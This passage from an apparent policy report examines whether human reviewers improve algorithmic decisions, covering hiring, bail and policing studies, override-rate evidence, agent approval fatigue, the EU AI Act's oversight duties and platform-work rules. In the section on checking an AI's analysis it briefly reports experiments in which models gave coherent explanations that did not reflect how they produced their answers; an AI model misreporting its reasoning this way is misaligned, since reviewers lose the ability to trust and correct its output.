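Some errors also do more harm than others. Suppose all 1,000 outputs are refusals, and wrongly refusing a claimant does twice as much harm as paying someone who isn't entitled. Without review, the 100 wrongful refusals count as 200 units of harm. The overconfident reviewer leaves 50 wrongful refusals and adds 90 undue payments, for a total of 190. She would then do slightly less harm than having no reviewer, even though she increases the total number of errors.

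### Professionals who chose whom to hire and fund

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers prevent discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, January 2025). The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as applicants. Each applicant added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for a job, and played a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, while a "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

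In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. 460 of the professionals worked without AI, 474 saw grades from the fair version of the AI, and 477 saw grades from the generic version. The generic version strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals who used it that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. All the professionals earned more if the people they chose performed well.

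The warning did not help. Participants followed the generic version of the AI as readily as the fair one. Those working without AI favoured women and Germans. The generic version shifted choices against women and Italians, while the fair version removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

Yet the participants hardly deferred to the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore interpret the behavior as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The AI's weak influence on each choice still changed the overall pattern across more than 5,000 choices.

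The experiment gave reviewers little chance to contribute anything of their own. They knew six facts about each applicant and had not met any of them, whereas the 13 professionals whom the researchers later interviewed thought their strength was judging individual circumstances. These professionals also put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They wanted guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they got no feedback on whether decisions turned out well.

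Three earlier experiments in the Netherlands, published by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc in 2023, looked for automation bias in public decisions. Participants assessed teachers using a performance prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The first group was no more inclined to follow it than the second, so the researchers found no automation bias. This comparison would not detect people who defer too readily to any adviser, human or machine.

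Their second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants more often accepted a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether a person or an algorithm had made it. The researchers call this selective adherence. It did not appear in their third experiment, which they ran with civil servants soon after the childcare benefits scandal. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The evidence for selective adherence is therefore less consistent than the evidence against a special deference to algorithms.

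Police officers also follow advice selectively. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch officers recommendations from a realistic mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed advice that matched their professional intuition, and explanations made no difference to their trust. Such officers may catch a faulty recommendation if their intuition is sound, but even a fair system won't correct them if their intuition is wrong.

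### Judges who override bail predictions

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines real decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where software advises judges on whether to release defendants before trial. The law allows the judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. The study covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants whom the software recommended releasing, and released 54% of those whom it recommended detaining.

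The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a simple count of misconduct would favour strict judges, since people in jail cannot miss court. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The judge had detained some of those defendants, so nobody could observe how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigns cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate their behaviour from the records of judges who released nearly everyone at a given level of risk.

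The judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than a coin toss. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so their override rates would not have identified them.

The better judges seem to have made good use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Letting only the better judges override the algorithm would be difficult, because the estimates for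 individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably.

This test covered decisions based on paperwork rather than hearings, since judges usually made up their minds from a written report before they spoke to the defendant, and hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. A judge who questioned defendants properly might learn more, or might form more misleading impressions.

Research in other fields gives mixed results. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which managers who often overrode hiring recommendations hired worse employees. They also cite one in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they knew more. In American child welfare, caseworkers who overrode a screening tool may have made decisions more accurate and reduced racial disparities.

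*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises the broadest comparison, a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while tasks such as writing showed gains. Adding people lowered performance when the AI was the better of the two, as the arithmetic above suggests, and combining them helped when the AI was not better. Matching the better of the two is a demanding standard, since a combination can fall short of it and still do better than people working alone.

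Judges may also follow software for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. She argues that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, who may, for example, expect less blame if a release goes wrong.

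Public pressure does not seem to improve reviewers' decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed.

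### What an override rate can show

Campaigners often cite low override rates as proof that officials rubber-stamp software's output. A well-known case is VioGén, a system Spanish police have used since 2007 to estimate the risk that an abusive partner will attack a woman again. The score helps determine whether she gets police patrols or a place in a shelter. Officers can change the score but keep it in 95% of cases, according to *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit by Eticas, a Spanish group that examines algorithms.

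Good and bad reviewers can both accept 95% of a system's outputs. In the earlier example of 1,000 benefit claims, where the software gets 100 wrong, suppose two officials each override 50 outputs. If the first overrides only wrong outputs, 50 errors remain. If the second chooses at random, the overrides correct 5 errors and create 45 on average, leaving 140. If the software made only 10 mistakes in 1,000 claims, a perfect reviewer would override 1% of them.

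Figures on later harm to women in Spain also cannot show whether human reviewers correct the algorithm. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, 8% of women scored "negligible" and 14% of those scored "low" reported further harm. Current or former partners have killed at least 247 women after a VioGén assessment. Judges reviewed 98 of these killings, and in 55 the score had been negligible or low.

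Those 55 cases are 56% of the reviewed killings. By comparison, about 85% of the women in active cases in November 2024 had scores indicating little risk, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The figures cover different periods, but they suggest that the scores have some predictive value. They can't show what an attentive officer would have noticed in the 55 cases. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, says in BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* that nobody has good answers about how officers use the tool.

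In Poland, the low override rate probably reflected clerks' lack of authority rather than trust in the system. From 2014 to 2019, job centres used a computer-based interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights. Clerks rarely changed a profile, and HIIG, a Berlin research institute, explains that the rules made this difficult. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work. The government later scrapped the system.

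A change in a tool used by US immigration officers provides stronger evidence of deference. The tool recommended whether to detain or release people until June 2017, when it stopped recommending release. If officers were judging cases independently, they should then have overridden far more of its recommendations to detain. *Risk Assessment as Policy*, an article on the tool, shows that the probability of an override rose only slightly. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who decided on release. The officers may have been following the government's tougher stance on immigration rather than the tool, but either way, their review did not protect the people it was meant to protect.

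### Green, Elish and Huq

In 2022 the American researcher Ben Green used evidence of this kind to argue against rules requiring human oversight. Legislators assume that people can provide this oversight, he argues, but research gives little reason to think so. An agency can still cite an official's oversight to justify adopting a flawed system, and then blame that official when the system does harm. Wilson and colleagues quote his conclusion that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". Green would require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and then to submit their case to public review.

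The Dutch childcare benefit model supports part of Green's argument. Officials examined every application it selected, and the agency still uses that review to justify selecting people by software. Green's objection would also apply to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, if companies complied without testing their reviewers.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame, which protects the system and its designers. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of both focused on the operators' mistakes, although the operators had to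 act on confusing information from automated equipment.

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. In a 2020 article, he concluded that accuracy, a chance to participate, reasoned treatment of the individual and effects on other people all fail to justify one. Human decisions are also biased, and nobody can inspect a judge's mind to check the reasons she gives. He would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision. A risk score is calibrated if, for example, about 20 out of every 100 people with a score of 20% go on to do what it predicts.

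A tenth of the judges in the bail study improved on the algorithm, so a defender of human review can argue that the study shows a failing of most reviewers rather than of review itself. This is a reason to look for ways to train reviewers, but not to assume that any given reviewer helps.

Calibration also has limits, because scores can be accurate on average for a group of claimants and still be wrong for one of them. The cleaner whose employer reported two months' pay in one month might have a wrong score for a reason that appears nowhere in the data. Huq could answer that an official might miss the reason too, but an official can telephone the cleaner, and a right to good calibration would not require anyone to do so.

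Accuracy is also a suitable test only if a decision has a correct answer. Researchers can check whether a defendant came to court, but no later event will show whether a Dutch parent with a missing signature deserved leniency, because that is a question of judgement. The experiments provide little evidence about decisions of that kind.

The most important reply is that the arguments for a hearing and an answerable official don't depend on accuracy. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, alongside equal treatment. The experiments don't refute this reply, but it doesn't support the rules that Green attacks. An official who approves a file without speaking to the claimant hasn't given them a hearing. To meet Elish's objection, the person who answers for the decision would also need the power to change the system, which few caseworkers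 have.

### Checking an AI's analysis, or an agent's work

Most of this research concerns software that produces a score or a yes-or-no recommendation, but general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, can write the whole analysis. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that this defeats the purpose of human review. With a risk score, the software does the statistics and the official adds what she knows about the case. But if an AI system summarises 200 witness statements, an officer can find what it missed only by reading them all herself, so the summary saves her time only if she doesn't check it for omissions.

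Reviewers cannot rely on a system's account of its own reasoning. Relins and Birks cite experiments in which models gave coherent explanations that did not reflect how they had produced their answers. They want police forces to stop using general-purpose AI in operations until researchers have worked out how to evaluate it for particular tasks, and to prefer purpose-built tools where they exist.

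Their argument is most convincing for omissions. Other mistakes are much easier to check, since an officer can quickly see whether a quoted sentence appears in a statement. A police force could also have analysts redo a random sample of summaries in full to estimate how often the system leaves out something important, but this would not correct omissions in the cases outside the sample.

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, produce plans, messages and results faster than users can read them, and users have to approve the agents' actions while doing their own work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

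Overseeing machines may also make people worse at it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that an operator who rarely does a task loses the skill to take over when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues think the same is happening with agents. They also fear that, because developers train AI systems on human feedback, careless approvals could lead later versions to produce poor work. Their position paper draws on older research and early reports from programmers, so it is uncertain how quickly overseers of agents lose their skills.

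### Work design, training and time

Researchers have proposed many ways to help reviewers but have measured gains from fewer of them. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with four groups of three people, all with a background in computer science or psychology. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistakes the AI tended to make, or to focus on borderline cases.

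The participants wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful contribution of their own and contact with other reviewers. Faas and colleagues turned these wishes into twelve recommendations for designing reviewers' software. The recommendations draw on research into what makes jobs satisfying, because a reviewer with enough information and authority can still be too bored to use them. The workshops did not test whether the recommendations would make grading more accurate, or how much time accurate checking would take.

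Mitchell and colleagues suggest deliberate interruptions at risky steps, training to recognise fatigue, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without the system. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the Joint Research Centre's experiment, recommends giving reviewers clear guidance on when to override the system and data on their own performance and possible biases. Such data would address the professionals' complaint about feedback. The bail researchers think that teaching judges to consider whether a defendant can afford bail might improve their decisions, but they have not tried it.

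Giving reviewers better information has some experimental support. Angelova and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI predictions made radiologists more accurate on average only when the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient. Explaining the AI's advice is less promising, since explanations did not affect Dutch police officers' trust in it.

An agency could test these measures on its own staff. It could mix claims with known answers into the normal workload, give some reviewers more time, training or feedback than others, and count both the errors they fix and the correct outputs they reverse. Green's proposal would require such evidence before the agency relied on its reviewers as a safeguard. The test would have to use the agency's normal targets and penalties, because reviewers who can spot a mistake may still be afraid to correct it, as naviHealth's former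 employees say they were.

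## The EU AI Act: from a coalition's demands to a duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets rules for AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a few uses and requires human oversight for others that it lists as high-risk. The duties on high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so there is no evidence yet on whether oversight under the Act works.

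### What the coalition asked for

On 30 November 2021, seven months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, 115 civil society organisations published a joint statement on how to change it. EDRi, which coordinated the statement, gives a total of 120 in its announcement, *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021). The signatories listed in AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* include the Dutch lawyers' committee that had won the SyRI case; the ADCU and Worker Info Exchange, which supported the Uber drivers; the union federation UNI Europa; and the Future of Life Institute.

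The Commission's proposal already contained an article on human oversight. The coalition's statement, which Statewatch's *EU: Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first* reprints in full, does not mention that article. The coalition wanted bans on some systems and duties for the organisations that use the others. It argued that much of the risk comes from how an organisation uses a system, which the developer cannot fully assess in advance. Like Amnesty International in the Dutch benefits scandal, the coalition did not ask for a human reviewer.

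The table follows the demands that bear most on human control into the final Act.

| Demand in 2021 | Final Act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ban AI that predicts crime | Bans predicting a person's offences solely from profiling or personality traits | Weakened |
| Ban risk profiling in immigration control that restricts asylum | Treats such systems as high-risk | Refused |
| Rights assessment by every user of a high-risk system | Covers public bodies, private providers of public services, credit scoring, and life and health insurance | Weakened |
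| Public register of every use | Covers use by public authorities, with police and migration entries kept secret | Weakened |
| Notice to people affected | Covers listed systems that make or assist decisions about people | Largely adopted |
| Explanation of any AI-assisted decision | Covers significant decisions based on listed high-risk systems | Weakened |
| Right not to be subject to a system that breaks the Act, enforceable in court | Lets anyone complain to a supervisory authority | Refused |
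| Standards limited to technical matters | Leaves human oversight itself to a standard | Refused |

Groups outside the coalition also pressed for these changes. The European consumer organisation BEUC says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it successfully called for the right to an explanation.

The Act bans police from using AI to judge from profiling alone that someone is likely to offend, but lets them use it to support an officer's own assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. The legality of a use therefore depends on whether the officer had those facts before consulting the software, which will be hard for an outsider to establish.

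### A benefit tool, from developer to claimant

Suppose a company develops an AI tool that scores claims for income support, and a benefits agency buys it. One of the claimants is the office cleaner whose employer reported two months' pay in a single month. The Act lists AI tools as high-risk when public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits.

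The developer's duties come first. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current legal text, it must design the tool so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. It can build safeguards into the tool, specify measures for the agency to carry out, or do both. The officials who oversee the tool must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
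- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it with a button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

For the cleaner's claim, the tool might show both income figures and the month where they differ, and let the official enter a correction. The developer would also have to work out what a safe state means for a benefit, because few officials would dare to press the stop button if it stopped everyone's payments.

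Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act mentions. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, found that the law's history does not explain why. They also argue that the Act divides responsibility badly. The developer must enable officials to be aware of the bias, but the agency they work for controls some of its causes, such as heavy workloads. Awareness may not help much, since a warning made no difference to the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

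Before the agency first uses the tool, it must assess its effects on fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires it to describe how and how often it will use the tool, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how oversight will work, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The agency sends the results to the supervisory authority but does not need approval. Ben Green would require the agency to show that its officials can catch the tool's mistakes, but the article does not. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the article sets only a minimum, so a member state could demand such evidence from its own agencies.

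The agency must then choose its overseers. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they need "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Together with the information that the developer has to supply, this covers three of the four conditions of meaningful oversight. The fourth, time, is missing unless a court decides that it is part of "support". An agency that gave a well-trained official 200 claims a day could argue that it had complied. The article also does not protect officials from penalties for overriding the tool too often, penalties that naviHealth's former employees say they feared.

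The agency must keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months. If the logs record which files an official opened and what she changed, they could provide the kind of evidence that the Amsterdam appeal court wanted from Uber. But six months is short for welfare cases, since some people who received Robodebt letters had to account for earnings from five years before.

Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on those workers. Unions want a say over new systems, which is much more than a right to be informed. The duty may not help the agency's caseworkers at all, because the tool scores claimants rather than staff. The Act does allow member states and collective agreements to protect workers better, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended law. Unions hope to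 win more through the planned Quality Jobs Act.

The agency must also tell the cleaner that it uses the tool on claims like hers. If it refuses her claim on the basis of the tool's output, she has a right under the European Commission's *Article 86* to an explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if an official made the final decision, so it could have helped the Uber driver who, under the Dutch ruling, could not insist on an explanation of the software because he had been interviewed before his dismissal.

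How much she learns will depend on how courts interpret "main elements". If the agency says only that her income was too high, she still won't know about the double entry. BEUC argues that explanations must let people challenge a decision effectively, which in her case would mean naming the month. According to an article published by the research programme AlgoSoc, the right is likely to have limited practical effect, partly because it applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, as the GDPR does for solely automated decisions.

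The Act does not entitle the cleaner to have a person decide her claim. The developer and the agency owe the duty of human oversight to regulators. If an official approved the refusal without reading the file, the cleaner could complain to the supervisory authority, which could penalise the agency. To get a new decision, she would have to rely on national law or Article 22 of the GDPR, not the Act. The coalition had not asked for a right to a human decision, although its proposed right not to be subject to unlawful systems might have let her challenge a refusal made without proper oversight.

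### Two people to confirm a face match

The Act's most specific oversight rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

The word "separately" is important. Suppose a stadium's system wrongly matches 1,000 visitors with banned fans, and each guard wrongly confirms one false match in ten. One guard would confirm about 100 false matches, while two guards judging independently would both confirm only about 10. But if the second guard sees the first one's verdict and goes along with it, the total stays close to 100. Even guards who work separately will tend to be fooled by the same lookalikes, so the real figure would probably be between 10 and 100.

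Police, border and asylum authorities do not have to follow the rule if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, even though their mistakes could lead to an arrest or a deportation. When police search recorded footage for a suspect, another provision prohibits them from making a decision with adverse legal effects on someone "based solely" on the match, but one officer's confirmation might satisfy this requirement.

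### Systems that escape the duties

Robodebt would probably fall outside the Act. The Act's introductory text excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and Robodebt applied such a rule when it divided an annual income by a number of fortnights. The Dutch childcare model learned its weights from past cases, so it would probably count as AI. An agency could therefore avoid the Act by using a cruder system, even if that system did more harm.

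Developers can also exempt a system on the high-risk list if they judge it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a person's assessment. This exemption does not cover profiling, so the tool that scores claims would remain high-risk. But a tool that summarised the cleaner's documents for an official might be exempt, despite the problem of omissions that Relins and Birks describe.

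The developer makes this judgement itself. It must document its reasons, show them to authorities on request, and register the system. Since July 2026, however, the developer no longer has to include a summary of its reasons in the public register. Campaigners can see which condition for exemption it has claimed, but not why it thinks the system meets it.

The exceptions for migration and security go further. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security. Police and migration authorities register their high-risk systems in a section that the public cannot see. The coalition wanted the same rules to apply to the EU's large databases, several of which hold records on travellers and asylum seekers, but existing AI components in these databases have until the end of 2030 to comply. In Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, issued as the final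 negotiations began in 2023, the coalition again objected to AI that helps authorities violate the right to claim asylum.

Some of this secrecy has a reason, since a public description of how border police detect forged documents could help forgers. But the coalition wanted the register to show which authorities use risk scores and how many officers check them, and that information would not help forgers.

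### Who writes the standard on oversight

The Act does not define what makes oversight effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is hard to set a clear standard for effectiveness, or for when an overseer recognises automation bias, and that testing for either will be complex.

Much of what the duty of human oversight requires in practice will be set out in a technical standard. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that such standards translate legal requirements into specifications that developers can use to demonstrate compliance. Following a standard is voluntary, but a system that does so is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, are drafting the standards for the AI Act in a joint committee.

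In 2021 the coalition described these organisations as opaque and "largely dominated by industry actors". It wanted standards to cover only technical questions and legislators to make the political choices. Human oversight is difficult to divide this way. Whether a stop button works is a technical question, but how many claims an official can reasonably check in an hour also depends on how many wrongful refusals society will accept.

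When the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, it asked for measures to help smaller firms and societal groups take part, according to its Joint Research Centre. At a seminar whose slides CEN and CENELEC (2026) published, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) said that voting goes through national standards bodies and that it does not have an expert for each of the 34 countries. It may submit an opinion, which it called nice to have but with "limited teeth". The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry after a complaint about transparency and the range of experts on the committee. In a 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that the Commission's reply had clarified several aspects of its supervisory role.

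Because the work was late, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final formal vote on a standard if the public consultation on the draft goes well. In that case, comments from the consultation will go into the next version. A union could therefore point out a serious flaw in the oversight standard and still see the standard published unchanged. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus.

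According to DIN, the German standards body, the draft standard on human oversight was published in Germany on 7 August 2026 and consultation closed on 7 October. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) suggests that the draft is more demanding than Article 14 in some respects. It has sections on testing for automation bias, on overloaded overseers, on how quickly a person would need to react, and on what to do when no one could intervene in time. It also covers the independence of the two reviewers of face matches. The section on testing would meet part of Green's objection if it requires developers to measure how often overseers accept wrong outputs, but it would add little to the Act if it only recommends raising awareness.

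The draft groups oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. None of these headings mentions a person who approves every decision in advance. The committee seems to expect most overseers to be "on the loop" rather than "in the loop", in the terms used for the benefit agency.

Before a standard can create the legal presumption, the Commission must check that it meets the Act's requirements and publish a reference to it. Meanwhile, developers can consult other guidance, such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

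### The postponement to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to apply to listed systems, such as the benefit tool, from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment came into force that postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it postponed the duties from August 2027 to August 2028.

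The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the reasons. Standards and guidance were late, many countries had not set up their supervisory authorities in time, and compliance was costing more than expected. Without the standards, a developer who finished the benefit tool in early 2026 would have had to guess what "effectively overseen" meant, and might have had to redesign the tool once the standard appeared. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, machinery also received separate treatment after lobbying by the German chancellor.

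This is a better argument for delaying the developer's duties than the agency's, because a benefits agency does not need a technical standard to train its officials or tell claimants that it uses AI. The lack of supervisory authorities is a more relevant excuse, since the agency must send its rights assessment to one, but the agency could still have carried out the assessment. The postponement covers all these duties, including the notice and assessments that the coalition had asked for. In 2021 the coalition had objected to making the law depend on private standards bodies, whose delays later became a main reason for postponing it.

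The amendment also changed some duties. Organisations must now take measures to help staff who work with AI learn about it, but no longer have to ensure that they know enough. The separate requirement for trained overseers remains. An agency can refer to its existing data protection assessment instead of repeating it. Under strict conditions, agencies may now use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to check a system for discrimination, which may help people affected by biased systems. Earlier, the Act gave this permission only to developers of high-risk systems. The Dutch benefits agency might have found the bias in its childcare model sooner with such a check, but the Act does not require agencies to carry one out.

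The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply in December 2027 even if the standards are late again. However, systems already in use by then are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that has sold one copy of its recruitment software before the deadline can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

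The right to an explanation was not postponed and starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define these do not apply until December 2027, so an agency could argue that nobody can use the right before then. If the agency is already using the tool by that date and does not significantly change it, the cleaner might have to wait until August 2030.

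## Platform work rules: the European directive, the ILO convention and their extension to other workplaces

The AI Act does not give anyone a right to have a person decide their case, but people in the European Union who find work through an app have more protection. Under the Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, software may no longer close a courier's or driver's account by itself. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

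The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the UN agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards. On 12 June 2026, its annual conference adopted a treaty on platform work, the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), known as Convention 193. Its rules on automated decisions are weaker than the EU's, but countries worldwide can ratify it. The World Bank estimates that 435 million people earn income through such platforms, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

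### A courier loses her account in Ghent

Suppose a courier in Ghent delivers meals by bicycle. One evening, three customers in the same block of flats report that their food never came. She had left all three bags with the caretaker because the lift was broken. The platform's software has no record that the lift was broken, and it gives her a fraud score high enough to close her account.

Some of the directive's safeguards are preventive. The platform must tell a worker in writing, by her first working day, which decisions its systems take or support, the main factors they use, and the grounds on which it may close an account. Article 7 prohibits the platform from processing certain data, including data about her emotional state or private conversations, and from predicting whether she will join a union.

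Article 10 of the European directive requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. Software may flag a courier on a Friday evening, but it may not lock her out. The rule addresses the timing problem in the Dutch regulator's case against Uber, in which drivers lost income before anyone looked at their suspension. The drawback is that the platform needs staff at weekends, and a courier who really is stealing meals can continue until an employee reads the file.

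The platform must also have enough staff to oversee its systems. These staff need the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. The AI Act lacks this protection. The directive gives it to people who oversee and evaluate the systems, so a platform might argue that it doesn't cover an employee who closes accounts.

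If that employee closes the account, the courier must receive written reasons by the day the closure takes effect. Article 11 also entitles her to discuss the decision with a contact person and to ask for a review. She can mention the caretaker, who can confirm her version of events. The platform has two weeks to send a precise, substantiated reply to her request. If the closure infringed her rights, the platform must reverse it or, where that is impossible, compensate her.

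The directive does not define when a person has really taken a decision, so an employee who clicks "confirm" on every flag could still count as the decision-maker. National courts will have to settle this, as the Amsterdam appeal court did for Uber under the GDPR. The directive also does not require anyone to speak to a courier before closing her account. A courier who earns €450 a week would lose €900 while waiting two weeks for a reply.

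### The same courier under Convention 193

Now suppose she works in a country that has ratified Convention 193 and has no stronger national law. Before she starts, the platform must tell her that it uses automated systems and how far they affect her working conditions or access to work. It does not have to tell her which factors the systems use.

The software may close a food courier's account over a false report of missing food without anyone reviewing the decision. Article 17 requires governments to prohibit closures on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds, but closing an account over a false report is neither discriminatory nor obviously unlawful. The courier then has to ask for an explanation and a review, which the platform must provide "without unreasonable delay". One government might interpret that as three days and another as three months.

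| | EU Platform Work Directive | ILO Convention 193 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those that automated systems take or support | Those that an automated system generates |
| Who may close an account | Only a person | A person or software |
| Reasons for closure | In writing, by the day it takes effect | In writing, on request |
| Review | On request, with a reply within two weeks | On request, "as appropriate", with no fixed deadline |
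| Human role in the review | Staff with competence, training and authority | "Appropriate human involvement" |
| If the platform was wrong | Reversal or compensation | Whatever remedy national law provides |
| New systems | Consultation of employees' representatives | Information for workers' representatives |

The difference in the first row matters most if a person was involved in the decision. If an employee on the fraud team confirmed the closure, the platform could argue that the software did not generate the decision, and that Article 15 of the Convention therefore gives the courier no right to reasons or a review. Bot Populi, an online magazine on digital justice, points out this uncertainty. The word "generated" could cause the same trouble as "solely" in the GDPR. The EU directive avoids this problem because it also covers decisions that a system merely supports.

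Two other phrases in Article 15 could narrow the courier's rights. A platform must explain significant decisions that harm a worker's "working arrangements and access to work". Closing an account plainly affects both, but a platform might argue that a cut in her rate per delivery affects only one and so needs no explanation. Governments may also take into account a worker's "classification of status in employment", meaning whether the law treats her as an employee or as self-employed. Bot Populi fears that this could exclude self-employed workers from the right to an explanation. Valerio De Stefano (2026), a labour law professor in Toronto, disagrees in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, arguing that a government may adapt the procedure to self-employed workers but cannot leave them out. The definition of a platform worker supports his reading, because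 it applies regardless of employment status.

A platform that refuses to disclose how the fraud score works can invoke Article 24, which requires governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. The Convention has no rule for weighing this protection against the worker's right to an explanation. In the EU, a court or data protection authority can examine the disputed information and decide. A country that copied this procedure would give its couriers a much better chance of a useful answer.

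### What "appropriate human involvement" requires

The Convention could be read as allowing a platform to have software re-check the closure of a courier's account while an employee signs the reply. Bot Populi warns that a narrow reading would permit such rubber-stamping. De Stefano argues that this would not be a review, since the software would apply the same logic to the same data. He reads the Convention as requiring that a person be able to consider the courier's explanation, examine the facts and reverse the closure.

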